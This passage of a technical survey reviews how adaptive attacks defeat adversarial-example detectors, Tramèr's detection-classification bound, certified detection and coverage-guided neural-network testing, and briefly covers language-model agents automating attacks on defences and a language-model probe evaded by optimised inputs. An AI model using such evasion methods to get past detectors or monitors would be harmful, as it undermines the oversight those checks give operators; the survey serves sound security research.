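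A detector that applied principal component analysis to the outputs of several layers failed even against attacks that were not designed to evade it. Its designers had reported that its first stage caught 80% of attacks on ImageNet with no false positives. When tested on images made with the C&W attack, the first stage caught 62% on MNIST with a 37% false-positive rate, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with a 40% false-positive rate. The detector accepted an input only if every stage accepted it, so false positives accumulated across stages. The full system flagged 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

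Results for kernel density on CIFAR-10 conflict. Feinman and colleagues found that most C&W images had a lower density than their originals, but Carlini and Wagner found a higher density for 80%. Differences in the classifier or the attack's settings may explain this, but an operator can't rely on the density falling. The method did better on MNIST, where an attacker who knew the detector had to raise the distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. An attacker with a separate 5% of the training data succeeded with the same distortion as one who knew the detector fully.

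The dropout score was the hardest to evade. It caught 95% of ordinary C&W images on CIFAR-10, and the first attack designed to evade it failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the adversarial images. A second attack almost always succeeded, so testing only the first would have made the detector look fairly robust. The second attack needed about five times the usual distortion on CIFAR-10, but the changes were still invisible.

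### Later re-evaluations

Researchers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from leading machine-learning conferences, even though almost all the original papers had included an adaptive attack. The designers had often reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

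One of the thirteen was Roth and colleagues' 2019 detector, which adds random noise to an input and checks how much the scores in the network's last layer change. Roth and colleagues reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, and Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0%. The detector had worked because standard attacks produce images that either lie unusually close to the decision boundary or are classified with unusually high confidence. An attacker who knows this can look for images that resemble normal ones in both respects. Zhang and colleagues exposed the same weakness in mutation testing by searching for uncommon inputs.

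Training the detector on attacks gave more lasting protection. Yin and colleagues had trained one detector per class on adversarial examples aimed at those detectors, and built two systems from them. With a 5% false-positive rate and the 8/255 limit, the re-test lowered one system's robust accuracy from 30% to 11% and the other's from 55% to 37%. Further attempts lowered these figures by only about another percentage point. But even 37% was lower than the accuracy of an ordinary classifier trained on adversarial examples, which is a simpler defence.

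Detectors are harder to test than classifiers because the attacker must both fool the classifier and evade the detector. An attack can spend too much of the permitted change on one aim and fail at the other, for example by producing an image that the detector accepts but the classifier still labels correctly. The tester may then mistake a poor attack for a good detector. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) introduces an attack that avoids this problem and tests it on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. In every case, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0% and the detector's AUROC fell below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing.

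Two of the four detectors, Sperl and colleagues' alarm model for dense layers and the honeypot defence, use activations. The honeypot defence plants patterns in the network during training that attacks then tend to reproduce. It flags inputs whose activations resemble the network's response to a planted pattern. It had an AUROC of 0.994 against FGSM, and its designers had reported that only 2% of attacks got past it. With the same perturbation limit, Bryniarski and colleagues succeeded on every image at a false-positive rate of 5%, and on 93% of images when they set the detector to reject half of all clean images. The attacks on small photographs took a few minutes on a single graphics processor.

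### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a general reason to doubt high detection rates. He proved that anyone with a detector robust up to a distance ε can build a classifier robust up to ε/2. Here "detector" means the whole system, which labels an input or rejects it. It is robust on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε.

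The classifier handles an input as follows:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts the input, output its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all images within ε/2 of that input for one that the detector accepts, and output that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust up to 8/255 on a picture of a cat, and an attacker changes the picture by at most 4/255. If the detector accepts the altered picture, it must label it "cat", because the picture is within 8/255 of the original. If the detector rejects it, the search looks for an accepted image within 4/255 of the altered picture. It is certain to find one, since the original is that close and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 8/255 from the original, so the detector must label that image "cat" too. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a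 given number of errors can correct half as many.

Nobody could run this classifier in practice. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move up or down by as many as four levels, so the classifier may have to search up to 9³⁰⁷² images to label one. Finding an image the detector accepts without searching them all is a hard optimisation problem when the detector is a neural network. However, the construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and it uses unlimited computing power only to label images, not during training.

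The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 yields a detector that is robust up to ε. The detector rejects any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently, but searching for such an image is again impractical.

Tramèr used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors. He converted each detector's error rates into a lower bound on its robust accuracy:

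robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (classification error + false-positive rate + false-negative rate)

For a CIFAR-10 detector published in 2021, the three rates were 5%, 20% and 19%, so the claimed robust accuracy was at least 56% at an L2 limit of 4. A classifier built from this detector would be at least 56% accurate at a limit of 2. The best known classifier reached 10% at that limit. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results implied a classifier better than any known at the time. The table shows five of the 14.

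| Detector | Dataset | Perturbation limit | Claimed robust accuracy of the detector | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| *NIC* | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

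The detectors' designers had mostly tested against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of worst-case performance. On that reading, the Mahalanobis result would imply a classifier with 81% accuracy against perturbations of up to 10/255. The most robust network in Bunzel's 2026 catalogue is still less accurate than that, even at the smaller limit of 8/255. Either the Mahalanobis detector amounted to an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification, or an attacker who knew about the detector would do much better against it than the attacks in the original test did.

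The argument depends on whether unlimited computing power would make it easier to build a robust classifier. If it would, a very robust detector would be less surprising. Tramèr knew of no proof either way but gave evidence that the main obstacle is a shortage of data. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on adversarial examples can reach 100% robust accuracy on their training images and still fail on new ones. Researchers have also proved that for some artificial tasks, robustness requires more data, no matter how much computing power is available.

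The check can expose an implausible claim but can't establish that a detector is safe. The claim for Roth and colleagues' detector passed because it was below the best classifier's accuracy, but the attack by Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced that detector's detection rate to zero. The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that two steps of ε/2 can't add up to more than ε. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't satisfy this. The theorem also doesn't cover a jailbreak written from scratch, because it has no harmless original.

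### Limited access, higher costs and several layers

Keeping only the detector secret gives little protection, which weakens the objection that few real attackers know everything about the system. Carlini and Wagner tested attackers who knew the classifier but had to train their own copy of the detector on separate data. On MNIST, 84% of the adversarial examples that fooled a copy of Metzen and colleagues' detector also fooled the real one. Accepting 28% more distortion raised this to 98%.

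Keeping the classifier secret as well helps more. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best attacks crafted on a substitute network typically succeed less than half the time. But they point out that an attacker who sees only the system's final labels can, with enough queries, sometimes do as well as one who has the weights. An operator can make this harder by limiting queries and watching for users whose inputs repeatedly trigger alarms.

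Another reply is that a detector is still useful if it makes attacks harder. *Attack as Defense* (2021), which presents a detector that measures how easily an input's label can be changed, accepts that an informed attacker could evade it with high-confidence adversarial examples. The paper finds that such examples need larger distortions, and suggests adding a second detector that specialises in these. The combination would need its own adaptive test, because adding detectors also adds false alarms. In a first attempt to evade Roth and colleagues' detector, for example, the version with one source of noise caught 17% of the adversarial images, but the version with ten sources caught only 10%, because keeping false alarms at the same level required looser individual thresholds.

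*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes training the detector against attacks designed to fool it. The training is a minimax game in which the attack changes each image to increase the detector's error and the developer adjusts the detector's weights to reduce that error. Results for Yin and colleagues' detectors suggest that this kind of training can preserve some protection, but that developers may overestimate that protection if they train against too weak an attack.

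For language models, Wen and colleagues found that a probe's recall at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 1.00 to 0.48 when they optimised inputs against it. They recommend using the probe as one signal among several.

### Certified detection

A certified detector comes with a mathematical proof that, for a given image, no change within the limit can cause an undetected error, however much the attacker knows. Such proofs cover only a minority of images. Tramèr cites a certified detector from 2021 that guarantees robustness for 37% of CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 8/255. A certified classifier from 2020 guarantees it for 39% at 4/255. At twice these limits, the figures are 32% for the detector and 33% for the classifier. The close match fits the theorem, which implies that a detector should tolerate about twice as large a change as a classifier.

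The guarantee doesn't cover changes beyond the stated limit, some of which are hard for people to see. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that researchers have designed adaptive attacks on certified defences too.

### Standards for testing a detector

Carlini and Wagner recommend starting with a strong attack that takes many small steps, then showing that an attacker who knows the detector still fails. They ask researchers to report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, since a detector with 60% accuracy could be useful or worthless. They also advise testing on more than MNIST. One pixel-based detector they examined worked on MNIST only because the borders of the digit images are almost always black and the attacks had lightened them slightly. On CIFAR-10, it detected no difference between clean and adversarial images. Finally,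 they ask researchers to publish their code, which the designers of seven of the ten detectors had not done.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends that a tester with several attacks count the best one for each image. If one attack succeeds on half of the images and another succeeds on the other half, an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image.

The score should also cover the classifier and detector together. Bryniarski and colleagues fix the false-positive rate and count an attack as successful only if the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker chose and the detector doesn't flag the image. If the classifier gives that label for every image but the detector flags 6% of them, the success rate is 94%. Tramèr's robust accuracy also scores the two together, and it allows a direct comparison with ordinary classifiers. Robust accuracy can't be calculated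 from an AUROC alone.

Some results show that the attack was too weak. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence on MNIST whose designers let the attack change each pixel value by up to 0.5, yet it did not reduce accuracy to 0%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changes of that size can turn every digit into the same grey square, and a classifier can label only about a tenth of identical squares correctly. A correct attack would therefore have removed most of the classifier's accuracy, so the accuracy that remained was a sign of a faulty test.

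Tramèr and colleagues conclude that testers must design an adaptive attack by hand for each defence. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how far language models could automate this work. Among 1,652 papers that potentially described defences for image classifiers, they found 211 sufficiently distinct ones with public code. They could not get most of that code to run within a few hours, often because it relied on outdated software. The final benchmark has 51 implementations of detectors and other defences from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified versions written for teaching. An attack succeeds if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

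The best agent on the research code, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, defeated 11 of the 51 implementations, or about 21%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet defeated 18 of the 24 teaching versions, for about half a dollar per defence. The other 40 research implementations may still be insecure. No model defeated any of the 16 that used an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. More than thirty peer-reviewed defences had already failed in re-evaluations by human researchers. Carlini and colleagues also warn that an agent's success is not conclusive evidence against a defence, since they had simplified some of the defences or may have run them with poor settings.

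## Neuron coverage and the test generators it guides

Developers can also look for inputs that fool a network before they release it. A testing team that generates altered images needs a way to decide which ones to keep. For ordinary software, programmers often use code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run. Since 2017, researchers have adapted this idea to neural networks by recording which activations the tests produce.

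### From lines of code to neurons

Statement coverage is the share of a program's instructions that at least one test has run. Branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions, such as "if" statements, that the tests have produced. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a space-engineering standard that requires 100% statement coverage for software at two critical levels. Such rules exist because a test can't reveal a bug in code it never runs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that fails only when its input is one particular number. If the number has 32 bits, a random test has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of triggering the bug, but a coverage report would show that one branch had never run.

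A code coverage report is almost useless for a neural network. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, explain that a network's code mostly multiplies tables of numbers and applies a simple operation to each result. The code may contain many branches, but most depend on the size of the tables, which is the same for every input. The network therefore runs the same lines of code for a picture of a cat as for a picture of a dog. Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks and reached 100% line coverage every time.

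A network's behaviour varies in its activations, so testers have to use these in place of branches. A neuron whose output is zero has no influence on the next layer, much as a skipped line has no effect on a program's result. The analogy is loose, because an activation can take any value in a range and the tester must decide where "active" begins. A neuron also gets its role from training, not from a programmer who wrote it for a purpose. Pei and colleagues justified counting individual neurons by citing evidence that each tends to extract its own feature, but Szegedy and colleagues had found visible features in random combinations of neurons too.

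### Counting activated neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test has activated above a threshold t:

NC(T) = (neurons with an activation above t on at least one test in T) / (all neurons)

The formula printed in *DeepXplore* requires the activation to exceed t on every test, but the paper's text and experiments use "at least one". Suppose a network has three neurons, the threshold is 0.5, and four tests produce these activations:

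| Test | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2/3 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2/3 |

Test B doesn't increase coverage because test A had already activated neuron 1. Neuron 3 never passes the threshold of 0.5, so coverage ends at 67%. With a threshold of 0.3, test D would activate neuron 3 and coverage would be 100%.

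Test D is the first to activate neurons 1 and 2 together, but it doesn't increase coverage because earlier tests had already activated each one. The same limitation applies to the example that Pei and colleagues use to explain why coverage is needed. They imagine a network that separates faces from cars and mistakes a clown for a car because the neurons for "nose" and "red" are both active. An ordinary face and a red car would already have covered both neurons, so neuron coverage would give no reason to try the clown.

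### DeepXplore

DeepXplore, the tool that introduced neuron coverage, tests several networks that perform the same task and uses disagreement between them as its test oracle. If two driving networks steer right and a third steers left for the same road image, at least one of them is probably wrong, and nobody has to label the image to detect this.

The tool starts from a seed image that all the networks put in the same class c. It picks one network j and one neuron n that no test has activated yet, both at random. It then changes the image in small steps to increase

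obj(x) = Σₖ Fₖ(x) − λ₁ Fⱼ(x) + λ₂ fₙ(x)

where the sum covers every network except j, Fₖ(x) is the probability that network k gives to class c, and fₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n. The first term keeps the other networks at their original answer, the second drives network j away from it, and the third activates the new neuron. The settings λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much the second and third terms count.

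Suppose three networks each give "car" a probability of 0.9, neuron n outputs 0, λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.1. The objective is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 + 0, or 0.9. If changes to the image lower the probability from network j to 0.2 and from the other two networks to 0.8, and raise the neuron's output to 1, the objective becomes 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1, or 1.5. The tool finds these changes by computing how each pixel affects the objective, as FGSM does for a network's error, so it needs the weights of all the networks. It saves the image once the networks disagree, then moves on to another seed.

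Because the changed input doesn't have to keep the seed's label, the changes can be large enough to see. The user can restrict them to realistic ones, such as brightening or darkening the whole picture or adding black rectangles that imitate dirt on a lens. For Android programs, DeepXplore can only add entries to the file that lists a program's components and permissions, so that the program keeps working.

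Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five tasks: recognising digits, classifying ImageNet photographs, steering a car, and detecting malicious PDF files and Android programs. From 2,000 seeds per network, they found between 789 and 2,000 inputs on which the networks disagreed. Finding one took less than a second on a laptop, on average. One driving network correctly turned left when shown a photograph of a road, but turned right, towards the guardrail, when the photograph was slightly darker.

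### What the coverage figures measure

Existing test data left many neurons uncovered in some networks. With a threshold of 0.75, the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks with 52, 148 and 268 neurons, although each network labelled at least 98% of the images correctly. Hardly any realistic digit may be able to activate some of the uncovered neurons. The full test set of PDF files, by contrast, reached 100% coverage.

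The threshold strongly affects these numbers. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 random MNIST images covered nearly 100% of the neurons in another digit classifier when any positive activation counted. A tester using that threshold would almost immediately run out of new neurons to cover.

DeepXplore's tests covered 34.4% more neurons on average than the same number of random test inputs, and 33.2% more than adversarial examples, as expected of a tool that searches for inactive neurons. A more informative experiment compared DeepXplore with and without its coverage term on MNIST. In three runs, the term raised neuron coverage by only about one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14%. It also increased the average distance between the generated images and their seeds by 7% to 30%, which Pei and colleagues took as a sign of more diverse tests. But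 in this experiment the tool could only brighten or darken the whole image, so a larger distance mainly meant a larger change in brightness.

Another experiment supports the idea that activated neurons reflect what a network has recognised. In the digit network, an image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons. On average, two images of the same digit shared 74 activated neurons, while two images of different digits shared 46. Tests that activate different neurons therefore tend to differ in content, at least between classes.

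Pei and colleagues also used the generated inputs to retrain networks and to find mislabelled training data. They added 100 of the inputs to the MNIST training data, labelled by a majority vote of the networks, and retrained. This improved accuracy by 1% to 3% more than adding the same number of random or adversarial images. In another experiment, they trained a network on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled 1, and searched for images that this network classified as 1 and a cleanly trained network classified as 9. They found 95.6% of the mislabelled images by looking for the training images most similar to these. A developer who suspects tampering would need clean data to train the second network.

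Disagreement fails as an oracle when all the networks make the same mistake. Disagreements are also hard to find when the networks are very similar. For two small digit classifiers whose training sets differed by 10,000 images, DeepXplore needed 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. It needed 616 when the sets differed by 100 images, and found none within 1,000 steps when they differed by one.

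### DeepGauge's finer criteria

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues found that adding adversarial images to a test set of ordinary ones barely changed neuron coverage on MNIST or ImageNet, at any of the four thresholds they tried. They blamed two features of the measure. First, it applies the same threshold to every neuron, so a neuron whose activation always lies between 5 and 6 is covered by any test, while one that never exceeds 0.1 may never be covered. Second, DeepXplore rescales the activations in a layer separately for each input, so the same scaled value can stand for a weak signal on one image and a strong one on another.

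DeepGauge instead gives each neuron its own range. The tester runs the training data through the network and records the lowest and highest activation of every neuron. For k-multisection coverage, the tester divides this range into k equal sections and counts how many of them the tests have reached:

KMNC(T) = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons)

Suppose a neuron's activations ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5, so each section is 2 wide. Tests that produce activations of 1, 1.5 and 7 reach the first and fourth sections, for a coverage of 2/5 on this neuron. An activation of 12 adds nothing to this score because it lies outside the range.

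Two other criteria count such cases. If U is the number of neurons that some test has pushed above their training range, L the number pushed below it, and N the number of all neurons, then

boundary coverage = (U + L) / 2N

strong activation coverage = U / N

Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. If the three neurons in the table of four tests form one layer, neuron 1 is the most active on tests A and B, and neuron 2 is the most active on tests C and D. Top-1 coverage is therefore 2/3. A related measure counts patterns, which are the different combinations of most active neurons across all layers.

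To try out the criteria, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues measured the coverage of the 10,000 MNIST test images, then added 10,000 adversarial versions made with one attack and measured it again. These are the results for the network with 148 neurons:

| Criterion | Original images | With FGSM | With BIM | With JSMA | With C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection, k = 10,000 | 39.7% | 49.7% | 50.2% | 52.3% | 50.1% |
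| Boundary | 9.1% | 12.2% | 13.9% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| Strong activation | 13.5% | 16.2% | 18.9% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| Top-1 | 62.2% | 63.5% | 64.9% | 66.2% | 64.9% |
| Top-1 patterns | 787 | 1,210 | 1,140 | 1,395 | 1,389 |

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues concluded that raising coverage could improve the chance of finding defects. But adding each adversarial set doubled the number of test images, and adding tests can never lower coverage. All four attacks raised k-multisection coverage to nearly the same level, which would be expected if the extra images mattered more than the attack. The evidence for strong activation coverage is better, because adding JSMA images doubled that coverage while adding the same number of C&W images left it unchanged.

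Counting patterns stops being informative on large networks. On ResNet-50, which has about 94,000 neurons, 5,000 ordinary images produced 4,999 different patterns even with k = 1, so the count was close to the number of images.

### Surprise adequacy

DeepGauge records whether an activation falls outside the range seen in training, but not by how much. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) proposed scoring each test input's surprise by how much its whole activation vector differs from those of the training data. They argued that a good test set should include inputs at every level of surprise, from familiar to very unusual.

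Likelihood-based surprise builds on the kernel density that Feinman and colleagues used for detection. If f(x) is the estimated density of training vectors around the input's vector in a chosen layer, then

LSA(x) = −ln f(x)

A density of 0.1 gives a surprise of 2.3, and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9. For classifiers, the density estimate uses only training images of the predicted class.

Distance-based surprise compares two distances. The first, a, runs from the new input to the nearest training image of the predicted class. The second, b, runs from that training image to the nearest one of any other class:

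DSA(x) = a / b

Surprise is the ratio of an input's distance from its class to the gap between classes, b. If b is 4, an input at distance 2 has a surprise of 0.5, and one at distance 6 has a surprise of 1.5. This measure doesn't suit tasks without classes, such as choosing a steering angle.

Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise scores from 0 to an upper limit into n equal intervals and measures the share that contain at least one test. With a limit of 2 and four intervals, tests scoring 0.3, 0.4, 1.2 and 1.9 fall in the first, third and fourth intervals, so coverage is 3/4. The limit is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising but irrelevant, such as a traffic sign given to an animal classifier.

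Kim and colleagues found that networks made more mistakes on the more surprising images in the ordinary test sets. They compared their coverage measures with the earlier ones by starting with the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and adding 1,000 adversarial images from each of five attacks, one attack at a time. After all five additions, neuron coverage had risen only from 26% to 27%, while distance-based surprise coverage had risen from 66% to 84%. Strong activation coverage rose from 14% to 47% when they added 1,000 BIM images that the attack had kept altering well after the first wrong label. This is stronger evidence than the DeepGauge experiment provides, because making the test set a tenth larger could hardly have caused such a jump by itself.

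As a detector, distance-based surprise had an AUROC of at least 0.97 on MNIST but only 0.72 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10 when it used all neurons. The AUROC of likelihood-based surprise depended heavily on the layer. In the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, it was 0.38 against C&W because the adversarial images were less surprising than normal ones. A tester who used this score to select only surprising inputs would tend to leave those images out.

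Kim and colleagues also used surprise to choose images for retraining. They retrained the network on 100 adversarial images drawn from either part or all of the surprise range, then measured its accuracy on all images from the same attack. Drawing from the whole range gave the best result in 13 of 23 settings. The paper's headline gain of 77.5% is a relative increase in accuracy on FGSM digits, from 15.6% with images from the least surprising quarter of the range to 27.7% with images from all of it, so the retrained network still misread most of the digits.

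### The fuzzing loop

DeepXplore computes the direction in which to change an image. Fuzzers such as TensorFuzz and DeepHunter, both from 2018, try random changes and use coverage to decide which results to build on. Security testers had already found many serious bugs in ordinary software this way. The fuzzer keeps a collection of inputs, the corpus, which at first contains only the seeds, and repeats five steps:

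1. Choose an input from the corpus.
2. Mutate it at random.
3. Run the network on the result and record the activations.
4. Check for a failure, and save the input as a test case if there is one.
5. Check whether the input adds coverage, and if it does, put it in the corpus.

The fifth step applies even to inputs that cause no failure. A single random change is unlikely to trigger a rare fault, but an input that has put the network into an unfamiliar state may be only a few changes away from triggering one. Without this step, the fuzzer would keep mutating the original seeds and would have to reach the fault with a single change.

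TensorFuzz is more likely to pick recent additions to the corpus for mutation. An input's chance of being picked is proportional to e^(-age), so three inputs with ages of 0, 1 and 2 have chances of about 67%, 24% and 9%. For images, the mutation adds random noise, and the tester can limit the total change from the original seed so that the seed's label should still be correct. For text, the mutation inserts, deletes or replaces one character.

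Odena and Goodfellow rejected neuron coverage and boundary coverage for TensorFuzz because a few examples can be enough to reach full coverage. They also wanted a measure that works on networks of any design. TensorFuzz therefore stores the activation vector of every input in the corpus, often from only the last layer or the one before it. A new input adds coverage if its nearest stored vector is more than a distance L away. Suppose the stored vectors are (0, 0) and (3, 0) and L is 1. An input with the vector (0.5, 0) is only 0.5 from the first, so the fuzzer discards it. An input with the vector (1.5, 1) is about 1.8 from both, so the fuzzer adds it to the corpus. A nearest-neighbour detector makes much the same measurement but uses a large distance as a reason to reject an input.

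The failure check depends on what the tester is looking for. Odena and Goodfellow looked for inputs that made a network's calculation return "not a number", the value a computer gives for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. They deliberately trained a digit classifier with a badly written error function that could cause this. The classifier was 98% accurate and no image in MNIST triggered the fault, but TensorFuzz quickly found inputs that did, from several random starting points. This experiment shows that the fuzzer can find a rare fault that ordinary test data misses, but not how common such faults are in networks where nobody has planted one.

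They also used TensorFuzz to look for unwanted output from language models that generate text one character at a time, and for inputs on which a network and its quantized version give different outputs. Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time. The original network serves as the oracle.

DeepHunter can use any of six coverage criteria to guide test generation. It mutates images in ways meant to preserve their meaning, so it counts a changed label as an error. Its developers ran it on seven networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They reported that guidance increased coverage significantly and that the tests exposed wrong labels, including errors that appeared only after quantization. These quantization errors matter to developers who test the full network and then ship a compressed version for phones.

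*Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes several later tools that vary the steps of the loop. DLFuzz makes small changes to an image that activate more neurons, and DeepSmartFuzzer uses tree search to find a series of mutations that gives the most coverage. Another fuzzer uses a genetic algorithm guided by neuron coverage, and TestRNN applies coverage to a type of recurrent network.

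### Combinations, paths and test selection

Several newer criteria address the problem of the clown's red nose by measuring neurons in combination. *Themis* (2024) lists DeepCT, which measures combinations of neurons within a layer, and others that follow paths of connected neurons through the network. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes criteria for pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Under one of these, two inputs cover a pair if both neurons change sign from one input to the other while every other neuron in the earlier layer keeps its sign. This partly isolates the effect of one neuron on the other. The criterion is provably stricter than neuron coverage and needs more tests. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues note that tests guided by criteria of this type found more defects than random testing on networks of up to 400 neurons, but that it was unclear whether the approach would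 work on networks of realistic size.

By April 2025, Guo and colleagues had found 89 papers on coverage-guided testing. Coverage criteria now measure the range of inputs and the variety of outputs as well as internal states. Researchers use them to judge whether a set of tests is thorough, to generate new tests, and to select tests from a large unlabelled collection. To select tests, they rank inputs by how much coverage each would add and have people label only the highest-ranked. The selected inputs often become the seeds for the next round of fuzzing. Guo and colleagues point out that researchers who use coverage to guide test generation assume that broader coverage makes the tests more likely to reveal errors.

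## Whether coverage helps to find security faults

The case for coverage-guided testing combines three claims: adversarial inputs raise coverage, searching for inputs that raise coverage finds more faults than searching at random, and networks tested to high coverage are more robust. Any of these could hold without the others. For example, a fuzzer might find many faults by seeking higher coverage, yet a network retrained on those faults might remain just as easy to fool.

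### Do adversarial inputs raise coverage?

Adversarial examples often increase coverage. Coverage rose under some criteria in both the DeepGauge and surprise adequacy experiments, and later tests with other attacks had similar results. But coverage may rise only because an attack changes an image's activations, which happens whether or not the attack succeeds in causing an error.

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues tested whether coverage reflects a test set's ability to reveal faults. They applied adversarial perturbations to 1,000 ordinary test images but kept the changes too weak to alter the network's labels. The perturbed set caused no new errors and was a tenth the size of the ordinary test set, so they expected it to have lower coverage. Only their own criterion, of those they compared, gave that result. They concluded that the other criteria are sensitive to how unusual the perturbed images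 are and don't reflect a test set's ability to reveal faults.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute the assumption that perturbed images are worse tests than the originals. The perturbed images lie closer to the decision boundary, so they may reveal faults that appear when the developer later retrains the network. To check this, Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier, using a tool that plants mistakes developers typically make. The original images exposed 44 of these versions and the perturbed images 46. The difference is too small to show that the perturbed images are better tests, but it counts against the assumption that they are worse.

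Kim and colleagues also object to equating coverage with fault detection. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug usually covers much less code than a large suite that triggers none. A set of only adversarial images could likewise expose many errors and leave most of the network's normal behaviour untested. A good coverage criterion therefore needn't score such a set higher than a set of ordinary images, although researchers have assumed in many experiments that it should.

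### Does seeking coverage find more faults?

The fairest way to test whether coverage helps is to run the same search with and without coverage guidance. When Pei and colleagues did this for DeepXplore, the search found fewer disagreements with the coverage term, so the rest of the search evidently produced most of them. A tool can therefore report both high coverage and many faults even if the high coverage did not help it find the faults.

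Li and colleagues warned in 2019 that structural coverage criteria could mislead testers. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that the criteria are often less effective than adversarial methods. They also summarise a 2020 study in which Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage can be counterproductive, because the search may generate inputs that are less natural, and that coverage can correlate negatively with fault detection.

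One likely reason for the unnatural inputs is that, once a search has activated the easy neurons, it may be able to activate the rest only by distorting its images.

Distorted images also make fault counts unreliable. If a mutation has made a 3 unreadable, the image has no correct label, but a fuzzer that counts every changed label as an error still records a fault. Suppose one fuzzer reports 300 faults and another reports 200. If people can no longer recognise 40% of the first fuzzer's images and 5% of the second's, the first has found 180 valid faults and the second 190, so the ranking reverses. Comparing fuzzers therefore requires an independent check, such as human review, of at least a sample of the images.

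Full coverage doesn't show that the search is complete either. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that testers can still find new corner cases after neuron coverage reaches 100%.

### Does higher coverage go with a more robust network?

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, examined this question on 100 networks. They trained 25 image classifiers of several designs on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and attacked each with FGSM, JSMA and C&W. They then retrained each classifier three times, each time adding the images from a different attack to the training data, which produced another 75 networks. The experiments took more than 6,000 GPU hours.

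For every network they computed eight coverage criteria, two measures of robustness, and 15 measures of how well the attacks and the retraining had worked. The first robustness measure, the Lipschitz constant, limits how much a change in the input can affect the output. For a fully connected layer it is

α = max over neurons of (sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights)

If one neuron has the weights 4 and 1 and another has 0 and −2, the absolute values of the weights sum to 5 and 2, so α is 5. Changing each input by at most 0.1 then changes each activation by at most 0.5. In a network with a simple chain of layers, the constant for the whole network is the product of the layers' constants. This bound may overestimate the change, because the worst case in one layer may never coincide with the worst case in the next. The other measure, the CLEVER score, estimates the smallest change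 to a given image that can alter the network's label.

Dong and colleagues compared the measures using Kendall's rank correlation, which checks whether two measures put pairs of networks in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

Suppose four networks have coverage of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and robustness scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. Four of the six pairs are in the same order on both measures and two are not, so Kendall's τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no association.

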